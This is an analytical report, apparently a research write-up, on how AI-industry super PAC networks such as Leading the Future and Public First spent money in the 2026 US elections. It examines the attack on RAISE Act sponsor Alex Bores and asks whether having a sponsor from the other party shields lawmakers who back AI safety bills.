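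That is weak evidence that Republican voters respond better to the network's money, because many of the Republicans it backed were already favourites. Fox News described Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma as frontrunners, and Trump had endorsed both. Hern also received about $808,000 from Public First's Republican affiliate, so the rival networks were helping the same likely winner. A single defeat in a handful of Democratic contests is also weak evidence.

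Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits". If he is right, their support usually reflects what a candidate already believes and is not a reward for changing position on a bill. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thought lawmakers across the board might become afraid to anger an industry that had spent heavily and would probably do so again. Both could be true, since the groups could elect allies while making other lawmakers afraid to oppose them.

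Adding the other AI committees, including Public First's, reverses the partisan balance. Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* lists $35.7 million in AI super PAC spending for Democrats and $25.5 million for Republicans by the start of November. But the Democratic total includes $19.2 million in support of Bores, and without it the committees had spent considerably more on Republicans.

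### Safe seats and the November results

Leading the Future spent most of its money on primaries. It spent $27.38 million on them, including about $8 million against Bores, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The network considered primaries better for making candidates known and influencing their approach to AI policy. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), which cites WIRED.

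Sledge found that the two large networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that contested general elections had received only 5 percent of their direct spending. Bot Mutiny relayed that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, with 31 percent, or about $2.3 million, going to competitive contests. All of that competitive spending supported Darline Graham, the Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. The 5 percent figure leaves out the campaign's last week, and the final share was probably somewhat higher because spending on Graham continued.

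Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. The network may also have stayed out of marginal seats to avoid angering either party, or because its money would have made less difference there. Whatever the reason, it seldom risked handing a seat to the other party, which is one of the risks that bipartisan sponsorship would have to rely on to deter spending.

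Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still uncalled, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Public First had 10 winners out of 17. These results are weak evidence of which network campaigned better, because Leading the Future, like Fairshake before it, backed many likely winners, including some with almost no record on AI.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) found that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. American Mission's candidates lost in Montana, North Carolina and South Carolina. In Florida, Public First's Republican affiliate spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported. Democrats won across the country that night, so the results can't separate the effect of AI money from that of the candidates'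 party.

The published sums for Graham count different committees:

- NDTV Profit gave more than $4.1 million for Leading the Future, without a breakdown by committee.
- Sataua gave $4,801,981, the combined spending of American Mission and Building the Future. UA.News gave the same two committees a rounded $4.8 million.
- Miller and colleagues attributed $4.8 million to Building the Future, which they said had spent it through two campaign arms.
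- Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gave more than $2 million for American Mission alone.

The two committees appear to have spent about $4.8 million combined. The $2 million figure covers only one committee's part of that total.

Some winners may not act as the network hoped. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.13 million from Think Big, called for "federal guardrails" after his election to the House.

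### The attacks in the filings

Outside New York, AI groups spent little on opposing candidates. Bores is the only candidate Think Big reported opposing in Transformer's list, which runs to 1 December. The other 16 are Democrats it supported, and it spent $8.16 million against Bores, more than five times what it spent on any of them. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*, which itemises spending at the end of the primary season, from 12 June to 2 July, contains only one purchase marked as opposition, $70,738 for mail against Bores.

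Groups that favour stricter regulation or have taken money from Public First Action opposed more candidates, though for smaller sums:

| Group | Candidate opposed | Race | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Alex Bores (D) | New York House, Democratic primary | $8.16M |
| Guardrails Alliance | Jimmy Gomez (D) | California House | Over $1M |
| Guardrails Alliance | Aaron Flint (R) | Montana House | Over $1M |
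| Abundant Future | Saikat Chakrabarti (D) | California House | $621,000 |
| Defending Our Values | Briscoe Cain (R) | Texas House, Republican runoff | $98,000 |

The figures for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers, come from UA.News, and those for Chakrabarti and Cain come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Public First Action had contributed $500,000 to Abundant Future. These attacks also include Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million in advertisements against two Republican senators, as Gold reported.

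Committees can correct their filings, so early tallies may be wrong. Public First's Democratic affiliate initially reported spending about $1 million against Jackson in Illinois, then amended every item to zero. A tally made before the correction would have included a second large attack on a Democrat.

Cain's is the only case in the table in which a network that works with both parties opposed a Republican in a Republican contest. Defending Our Values was already spending $610,000 to support his opponent, Alex Mealer, who won the runoff 69 percent to 31. The $98,000 spent against Cain shows that a bipartisan network will sometimes attack a Republican when it has another Republican to promote. The sum is too small to show how much goodwill the network would lose by mounting a multimillion-dollar attack, and it came from the network that favours stricter rules.

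Leading the Future had reported no spending against any Republican by early July. Fear of Republican leaders could explain this, depending on which Republicans had sponsored bills the network wanted to stop and whether those sponsors were on the ballot.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes led it in the state Senate. Both are Democrats, but the bill also had considerable Republican support when it passed in June. Senators supported it almost unanimously, while in the Assembly the Democrats backed it and the Republicans split.

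Bores then ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its main target. Think Big reported spending $1,217,293.68 on the race by 13 February, more than four months before the vote (FEC, 2026).

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put Think Big's spending on the attack at $2.4 million in late March and $4.06 million at the beginning of June. The total then doubled to $8.15 million by 19 June. One filing in early June added $2.13 million, mostly for television.

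Bores's supporters started later but spent more. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic affiliate, had spent $484,000 supporting him by early March, about $3 million by the end of May and $10.8 million by the day before the primary. Guardrails Alliance and a smaller group called You Can Push Back also bought advertising for him.

Press totals range from $8 million to more than $40 million because reporters counted different spending. Rogelberg, in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), combined spending on attacks against Bores with supportive spending from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules. Others counted one network, both networks, or every outside group in the race.

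| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $8.16M against Bores | Transformer | Think Big's reported spending |
| About $15M for Bores | Sataua | Public First's network |
| $19M for Bores | Rogelberg | All super PACs favouring AI safety rules |
| $19,218,299 for Bores | Citation Needed | All the crypto and AI committees it tracks |
| $21.3M for and against Bores | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First together |
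| $27M for and against Bores | Rogelberg | Leading the Future and the super PACs favouring AI safety rules |
| More than $40M | Sataua | All outside money in the race |

The figures for the attack agree closely, but those for Public First's support differ. Subtracting the $8.16 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million, about $2 million less than Sataua's figure. Late filings or a different treatment of money passed to other committees could explain the gap.

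Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, ahead of Jack Schlossberg. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a moratorium on new data centers, as Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either side.

It is unclear whether the attack cost Bores the seat. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of victory. Calvin has an interest in portraying the attack as a failure, but the large sums that arrived to defend Bores give his account some support. Rogelberg reported that observers had expected Lasher to win anyway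 and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him. Leading the Future accounted for about a fifth of all outside spending in the race, so its effect would be hard to isolate even with good polling from before and after.

The network may have achieved its purpose without deciding the result. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides were also signalling to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning anyone who might lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support them. A lawmaker watching the race would have learned that a lead sponsor could draw $8 million in attacks, and that supporters might spend twice as much in response.

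### Would a Republican sponsor have protected him?

Leading the Future spent millions against Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, and nothing against Lasher, a cosponsor from the same party who was running for the same seat. It did so even though defeating Bores made Lasher more likely to reach Congress. This suggests that another cosponsor would have done little to protect Bores, since the network could as easily have ignored a Republican cosponsor in the Assembly and still attacked him.

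A Republican cosponsor would not have changed the Manhattan contest either, because it was a closed Democratic primary for a safe seat and Republican leaders had no reason to defend Bores. If the network feared angering them, it could have avoided spending against the cosponsor and still opposed Bores.

Democratic leaders had more reason to object, but the network's Think Big spent about $2.4 million during the same primary season supporting three New York Democrats in the House, Ritchie Torres, Joseph Morelle and Yvette Clarke. The network could therefore say it opposed one candidate rather than the party.

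A Republican co-lead sponsor might have mattered more than a Republican cosponsor. The network would have had two well-known sponsors to choose from, and a Republican running for Congress in a cheap primary might have been easier to attack. That could have spared Bores, but only by shifting the attack to his partner. If the Republican had stayed in the state legislature, the network would have had only Bores's congressional race to enter, and he would have remained the obvious person to make an example of.

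The closest case is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who led an AI transparency bill despite White House pressure to drop it. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate contest in June, Axios reported. His win shows that a Republican can lead such a bill and survive politically. But the FEC's records don't cover state races like his, and he was the bill's lead sponsor, not a Republican partner recruited to protect a Democrat.

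A Republican co-lead might also have changed the bill itself by insisting on lighter reporting duties from the start, and the network might have accepted that bill as it later accepted the weakened law. In that case, the concessions would have protected Bores, and Democrats could have made them without a Republican.

### The other sponsors

A wider comparison includes eleven sponsors of prominent AI bills. Three were state lawmakers who led bills without a Republican partner, and eight were members of Congress who worked in bipartisan pairs. Manny Rutinel's Colorado law covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it was not strictly a frontier AI bill, but he made his record on state AI laws central to his congressional campaign.

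For Democrats, the last column of the table relies on Transformer's list of Think Big's spending to 1 December. For Republicans, it relies on *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, whose log ends on 22 June, so the column could miss later support for Moran or Lawler.

| Sponsor | Bill | Lead partner from the other party | Date of bill | 2026 election | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
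| Alex Bores (D) | RAISE Act, New York | None | March 2025 | House primary in June, lost | Opposed, $8.16M |
| Scott Wiener (D) | SB 53, California | None | January 2025 | House, won in November | No spending listed |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado AI Act | None | April 2024 | House, won in November | No spending listed |
| Josh Hawley (R) | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Blumenthal | September 2025 | None, next in 2030 | Not on the ballot |
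| Richard Blumenthal (D) | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | September 2025 | None, next in 2028 | Not on the ballot |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | National framework | Trahan | 2026 draft | House seat, primary in June | Backed, $260,000 |
| Lori Trahan (D) | National framework | Obernolte | 2026 draft | House seat, primary in September | No spending listed |
| Ted Lieu (D) | House bill with Moran | Moran | July 2026 | House seat, primary in June | No spending listed |
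| Nathaniel Moran (R) | House bill with Lieu | Lieu | July 2026 | House seat, primary in March | No spending logged by 22 June |
| Josh Gottheimer (D) | House bill with Lawler | Lawler | July 2026 | House seat, primary in June | Announced support in April, no spending listed |
| Mike Lawler (R) | House bill with Gottheimer | Gottheimer | July 2026 | House seat, primary in June | No spending logged by 22 June |

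The network attacked one of the three sponsors in the table who had no partner in the other party, and there is no record of an attack on any of the eight who had one. This fits the idea that bipartisan sponsorship protects supporters, but with only one attack, chance could easily produce the same pattern. If the network had picked one of the 11 sponsors at random, the probability of picking one without a partner would have been 3 in 11, or about 27 percent. Leaving out the two senators who were not on the ballot raises the figure to one in three.

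The Wiener and Rutinel races are more informative than that calculation. Both candidates had led major state AI laws without a Republican partner before running for Congress in 2026, yet Think Big, the network's main group for opposing Democrats, reported no spending against either. So a Democrat could avoid Think Big's opposition without having had a Republican partner. Public First did transfer $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, but Bores had even more help and was still targeted.

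The network could have paid for several more attacks. Axios put its main committee's balance at $31.5 million at the end of June, a week after Bores lost, and Stan reported that it finished the election cycle with just over $20 million. But the backlash in Manhattan gave the network a reason to avoid another such attack, whether or not it helped Bores as much as Calvin claimed. By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying publicly that AI money in politics was not working. If the network lost confidence in attack ads, it would have spared sponsors in both parties, whether or not they had a partner from the other party.

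Most of the House bills also came too late to test whether bipartisan sponsorship protects their supporters. Lieu, Moran, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs in July 2026, after their states' primaries, so super PACs could have opposed them over the bills only in the November election. By then, Leading the Future was concentrating on safe seats and supporting candidates instead of attacking them. Trahan is the exception, because Massachusetts held its primary in September, but the pressure she faced came from a group that wanted stricter rules.

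Gottheimer's case is also hard to interpret, because Leading the Future announced in April that it would back him, three months before his bill with Lawler. His partnership with a Republican on that bill therefore can't have earned him the network's support. Leading the Future named four other House Democrats at the same time, but of the five, only Clarke appears among the candidates on whom Think Big reported spending. The network may have helped the others through issue advertising, or it may never have carried out its plans.

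The bills also differed in how much they threatened the industry. Lawmakers who want a partner from the other party often have to drop strict provisions or accept preemption, which Leading the Future wanted. When it backed Obernolte in May, it called him and the other incumbents it was supporting "proven legislative champions" on AI, Fox News reported. He avoided the network's opposition because it liked his approach, and he probably would have avoided it without Trahan too.

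A better test would be a strict bill whose Republican and Democratic sponsors both faced primaries soon after introducing it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill came closest in substance, since it would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal evaluation programme before release. But Blumenthal is not up for re-election until 2028, and Hawley not until 2030.

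## Reports of partisan anger at super PACs that back both parties

If fear of Republican leaders kept Leading the Future from attacking Republican sponsors, there should be some sign of it outside the spending records. Journalists have reported plenty of anger at the network from the White House, progressive Democrats and one of its own donors, mostly over its help for the other party or its resistance to regulation. The proposed defence depends on party leaders being angry about attacks on their own members who sponsored AI bills, and there is much less evidence of that.

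### The White House warning

The White House objected to Leading the Future before the network had attacked anyone. In October 2025, NBC News reported that Trump's officials resented that it had launched without consulting them and were angry that its money could help Democrats regain seats in Congress. They also disliked Josh Vlasto's past work for Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. One official told NBC that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would "not have the blessing of the president or his team", and that its donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

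Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the network picked its first target, Alex Bores, the following month. The warning therefore can't have been a response to an attack on a bill's sponsor.

The official threatened the donors because the network depends on a few of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave the network $25 million, and Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). These donors had also given heavily to Trump's side. Andreessen and Horowitz donated millions to a super PAC supporting him in 2024, and the Brockmans gave $25 million to his super PAC, MAGA Inc., in September 2025, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative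 to run $100 million campaign*. The Brockmans' gift came a month before the warning and made up about a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of that year, based on the total in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

Trump kept working with the donors. In March 2026 he appointed Andreessen to his council of science and technology advisers, and in September Brockman and five other executives signed his voluntary AI safety agreement. Officials may have penalised the donors in ways that nobody reported. But the White House depends on them for money, which gives it a reason not to carry out its threat.

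Leading the Future's clearest response to the warning was to pledge $5 million to support Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor of Florida, reportedly to strengthen its relationship with the White House. That was more than the roughly $2.9 million its party affiliates had spent supporting Republicans by mid-March, according to Popular Information's figures. Jax Today (2026) reported that the network gave $3 million on 4 March to a new state committee, American Mission Florida, which spent some of it on advertisements for Donalds.

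This may have earned the president's goodwill, but it did little for the network's policy aims. Public First Action began spending for Donalds too in mid-July, with an ad praising him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" on protecting children from AI. Chris Stewart, who runs the Republican super PAC in Public First Action's network, said in Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) that Donalds had been unequivocal about giving states a role. Donalds's spokesman denied that either side's money could sway him.

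Leading the Future also kept helping Democrats. Axios reported that it endorsed three more House Democrats in May 2026: Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres. A month later, its three biggest beneficiaries in federal races were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams.

The warning may have influenced which Democrats the network helped. Two Democrats it supported early on, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, were running in Illinois districts that Republicans had little chance of winning, so supporting them was unlikely to lose Trump's party a seat. That would have addressed part of the White House's complaint. But Leading the Future might have chosen the same districts without any warning, because a group seeking allies in Congress has its own reasons to prefer candidates whose party is sure to win.

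### A loyal alternative

Trump's allies also started their own group, Innovation Council Action. At the end of March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff who had founded MAGA Inc., announced that it would spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda. Popular Information reported that Trump's allies were irked to see AI money going to anything else, and that the new group was meant to placate them.

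Budowich promised to support policymakers who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't", whom the group's planned scorecard would have identified. A Republican who sponsored a frontier AI bill against the White House's wishes could expect a poor score. The White House's anger at Leading the Future gave that lawmaker no reason to feel safer, because it had helped to produce a second group that might attack Republicans, and the new group's friends in the White House were unlikely to object.

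The threat had come to little by June. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* searched federal and state records and found no election spending by the group, no donations to federal PACs, and no advertisements on Meta or Google. A video the group posted on YouTube had 15 views. On 29 April, an officer of the nonprofit filed to dissolve it, then revoked the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a related committee, Innovation Council PAC.

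A spokesperson told Transformer that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure remained accurate, and that its plans had never involved the closed committee. As a nonprofit, Innovation Council Action doesn't have to report its total spending until it files an annual tax return, so it could have spent money on other kinds of advocacy. But advertisements for or against federal candidates would have left a record. By June, many of the primaries in which it could have threatened a Republican in a safe seat were over.

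### Democrats and the network's money

Progressive groups tried to make the network's support embarrassing for candidates. QuitGPT, which organises a boycott of ChatGPT, asked politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. Its campaign page, *Bleeding the Future*, lists Indivisible, the Sunrise movement and End Citizens United among more than 50 organisations in the coalition. In June 2026, another progressive group, Demand Progress, launched a website that tracks which candidates the network supports and opposes. Its AI policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, argued that candidates who accept help from opponents of regulation lose credibility on the subject.

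Because super PACs act independently, a candidate can't refuse their help and can only disown their advertisements. The pledge can still hurt the network by making its support less valuable. If an endorsement loses a Democrat votes or volunteers, that Democrat has less reason to be grateful for it.

Hoyle's experience in Oregon suggests that some of them were torn. After the network endorsed her, she told Transformer that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", which sounded like criticism of her new supporters. She then hastily backtracked, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. She may have wanted to keep the network's help or to avoid becoming its enemy. Either way, the pressure from progressives was not decisive for her.

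At the end of September, Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires. He said progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose spending in primaries had angered many of them. The comparison is discouraging for sponsors of AI bills, because a group whose name has become a liability can keep attacking the same candidates through committees with other names. AIPAC had moved its election spending underground by the time the AI networks rose to prominence, according to Sledge.

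The party's leaders were less hostile to AI money than Casar was. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, convened a five-member commission on AI. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cited a report by The Lever, an investigative outlet, that the commission was filled with Democrats who had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. AI-linked money comes from both sides of the dispute over regulation, so receiving it doesn't show what a member thinks about regulation. But the members' seats on the commission suggest that a Democrat could accept such help without losing influence over the party's AI policy.

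### Ron Conway's two quarrels

One Democratic donor, the Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway, has fallen out with two super PACs that back candidates from both parties. The first was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, which said in August 2024 that it would support Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent in Ohio. Conway cut his ties with the group, according to *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024).

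Fairshake bought $12 million in advertisements supporting Brown's opponent just before Conway was due to meet Schumer, then the majority leader, to try to advance a bill the industry wanted. Conway sent a furious email to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and other crypto investors, as Moore (2025) described in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. The proposed defence relies on this kind of harm to super PACs. By opposing a Democrat, Fairshake lost a donor and risked its allies' standing with the leader who controlled the Senate's agenda.

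Fairshake carried on regardless and helped to unseat Brown. Conway had given it $500,000, less than 0.5% of what the group and its affiliates spent on the 2024 congressional races. If Fairshake expected to gain more from a new Republican senator than from the goodwill of one Democratic donor, losing Conway was a small loss.

The quarrel did not last. A year later, Conway joined Andreessen Horowitz in funding Leading the Future. In October 2026, three weeks before the election, Politico quoted Jay Carney, who works for Conway, as saying that Conway regretted having given the network money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, argued that the network had repeated Fairshake's mistake by courting donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves. It is unclear which moves upset Conway.

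Losing donors like Conway could make the network more dangerous to Democratic sponsors. Hashim expected its remaining donors to regroup with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. Without Democratic donors, the network would have less Democratic goodwill to lose when it chooses whom to attack. If it cared only about Republican opinion, it could oppose a bill's Democratic sponsors and leave their Republican cosponsor alone, so having that cosponsor wouldn't protect them.

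### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future lost a much larger sum because of anger inside OpenAI. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told the company's staff at the end of September 2026 that he had no plans to give the network another $25 million. He wrote that the network kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The New York Times, which obtained the message, reported that he and his wife had previously pledged the money. Leading the Future declined to comment to Reuters on the Times report.

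Casar claimed the withdrawal as a success for progressives, saying that "the pressure is working". Brockman pointed to his colleagues when explaining the decision, and Hashim and Irwin also attributed it to a backlash among OpenAI's employees. They said Transformer's reporting had helped to provoke the backlash, a claim that reflects well on their own publication. Progressive campaigners may have influenced the employees, but neither party's leaders appear to have played a part.

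The withdrawal came three months after the Manhattan primary in which the network spent more than $8 million against Bores. If that attack angered the employees, Leading the Future lost far more in donations than it spent on advertising against him. That would be a serious deterrent, but it would protect sponsors with or without a partner from the other party. OpenAI's staff could object just as strongly to an attack on a Democrat whose bill had only Democratic sponsors.

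The donors Li studied held back their own contributions, but OpenAI's employees could make their president's personal donations a problem for him at work even if they had given the network nothing. A network financed by executives of several AI companies could face this pressure at each company, while a retired investor who gives the same amount has no employees who might object.

The loss did not leave the network short of money in 2026, although it reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin. The missing $25 million matters more for 2028, when Leading the Future says it will spend again, as UA.News reported.

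### How the networks limit the damage

The networks' party affiliates make it harder for each side's voters to notice the help going to the other. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against midterm candidates. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate said Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican affiliate praised a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's affiliates also took opposite positions on Trump when supporting two Texas candidates, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of those advertisements mentioned AI.

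This may prevent some anger among voters, though a study of ad content can't establish how they would react if they knew who else the donors were helping. It does much less to prevent anger among party leaders and large donors, who can trace the spending through federal filings and press reports. The White House had identified the problem in October 2025, months before the first primaries. Sponsors who hope for a partisan backlash therefore have to rely mostly on these leaders and donors, because many voters will never learn that one network paid for both messages.

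Spending in safe seats reassures the insiders more, even when it helps the other party's candidates. The New York Times counted $52.6 million in such spending by Leading the Future and Public First Action, according to Common Dreams.

Leading the Future added a committee called Building the Future late in the campaign. The new committee could present general election spending as support for data centers and draw attention away from which party it backed. But Hashim and Irwin connected it to the network within weeks, when it reported no donations up to 30 September and then spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina.

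Graham's race was the first in which the network risked changing which party held a seat, and it sided with the Republicans. The White House's warning may explain that choice, but the network's donors included prominent Trump supporters who may have preferred a Republican anyway. A partisan choice like this could also annoy a Democrat such as Conway.

The network's support for Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is more relevant to bill sponsors because he had cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The network spent $200,000 helping him in the autumn anyway, and Hashim and Irwin treated this as a sign of how far it had strayed from its original mission. The spending may not show that cross-party sponsorship protected Moran, because his primary had been in March and by autumn no other Republican could replace him on the ballot. The network could no longer punish him without helping a Democrat,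 and $200,000 was an inexpensive way to stay on good terms with a likely winner.

### Anger over help and anger over attacks

Conway's quarrel over Sherrod Brown involved two grievances. Fairshake was attacking a Democrat, and because this was a general election, it was also helping a Republican take his seat. In the primary for a safe seat, only the first grievance applies, because the party will keep the seat whoever wins. Its leaders will punish the attacker only if they care about the targeted sponsor or resent outsiders interfering in their party's primaries.

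The campaign against Bores tested this on the Democratic side, and it provoked a reaction. As early as November 2025, Weigel wrote that becoming the network's first enemy had boosted Bores's campaign. Opponents of the network formed new groups to fight it, including Guardrails Alliance, whose Charlie Blaettler complained to Reuters that the network's "sole purpose was to oppose candidates who stand up for regulation". But the people who reacted were voters, activists and rival donors who wanted stricter AI rules. None of these reports describes a Democratic leader shutting out the network's representatives or warning off its donors because it had attacked Bores.

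Democratic leaders had little reason to respond strongly, since Bores was not in Congress and lost to a Democratic cosponsor of his bill. An attack on a sitting member of Congress might have produced a stronger response, but Leading the Future didn't attack one.

There was no equivalent test among Republicans, because the network had reported no spending against any of them by early July. Their leaders would have had ways to retaliate. When the network launched, the Republican National Committee was a client of the consulting firm of Zac Moffatt, Vlasto's Republican counterpart, according to Fortune (2025). The fear of losing such business could explain why the network left Republicans alone, as could a shortage of Republican sponsors worth attacking. The White House's own complaint makes it doubtful that leaders would have defended a sponsor whose bill they disliked. The White House wanted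 the industry's money to serve Trump's agenda, and a Republican working with Democrats on a bill Trump opposed would have been awkward to protect.

The reported anger seems to have influenced the network's spending in one case, by prompting its pledge to Donalds. Because of the anger, the network also lost the goodwill of one donor and, through OpenAI's employees, a second gift from another. There is no report that it made Leading the Future call off an attack. The network kept spending against Bores for months after the White House warned its donors. That spending carried little risk of angering Trump's officials, since they had complained that the network was too friendly to Democrats.

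## The legislative record: AI coalitions when the White House and donors object

After warning Leading the Future's donors, the White House took little action against the network. It has intervened more directly against AI bills, including one sponsored by a Republican.

A coalition behind a bill can fail in three ways. Members can defect by voting against the bill or withdrawing their names from it. Leaders can deny the bill a vote, so its supporters never have to show whether they would have stood by it. Or the president can threaten a veto, which raises the number of votes the bill needs. Protection from election spending helps mainly against defection, because a super PAC's threats work on individual members, and a majority leader can block a vote without threatening them.

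### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the moratorium, but nearly every Republican senator voted to remove it.

Republicans had their own reasons to abandon the moratorium. It would have stopped states from regulating AI for a decade without replacing their laws with federal rules, and some of those laws came from Republican states. In 2024, Utah became the first state to enact a law aimed specifically at generative AI, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main Senate champion, then gave up on the deal because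 she thought it left children and performers exposed.

After that, the moratorium was bound to lose, and its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The tally therefore overstates how many senators opposed preemption. The vote also did Republicans little harm with Trump, who still got the rest of the bill and signed it.

The industry had no super PAC network to punish anyone with at the time, since Leading the Future launched the following month. By the time supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill later that year, the network had promised to spend $100 million. They still failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but there was no recorded vote that might have shown whether any members had changed sides.

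Defeating the moratorium required less agreement within a coalition than passing a frontier AI bill would. A Republican who wants Utah to make its own rules and a Democrat who wants strict federal ones can both vote to protect state laws, but they may disagree once someone drafts the federal rules.

### The executive order and its Republican critics

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order couldn't displace state laws by itself. Only Congress can do that, Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

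Some prominent Republicans objected. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order "can't block states" and that Florida would keep regulating AI. Lau and colleagues noted that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, called the order "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said in February that regulation should be left to the states. In September, he and other Republican governors joined Democratic governors in urging the federal government to put guardrails on AI development, according to Gehrke (2026) in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*. That same week, Trump called concerns about AI a "hoax."

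None of these three had much to fear from an AI super PAC. Term limits prevented DeSantis from running again in 2026, Cox's term lasts until January 2029, and Bannon holds no office. Governors also have an interest in defending state powers on almost any subject. The three men's resistance is therefore weak evidence of how a Republican member of Congress would act before a primary.

### Doug Fiefia in Utah

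Doug Fiefia took a bigger risk as a first-term state representative. In January 2026, he introduced HB 286, with Michael McKell, another Republican, as its Senate sponsor (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). The bill covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

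A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) voted 8–0 to approve HB 286 on 27 January, with two members not voting. Then Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which means setting it aside without a vote. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The House never voted on the bill.

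FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), dates Snider's motion to 5 February, a week before the White House memo. UPR instead placed the memo a few days before the motion, which would make it the likely cause. The tracker's date fits a report by the public radio station KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), that the bill had been stuck since the beginning of the month. White House opposition therefore can't explain the initial delay unless officials had already objected in private. The memo may explain why House leaders never brought the bill back. The speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would continue to study the legislation.

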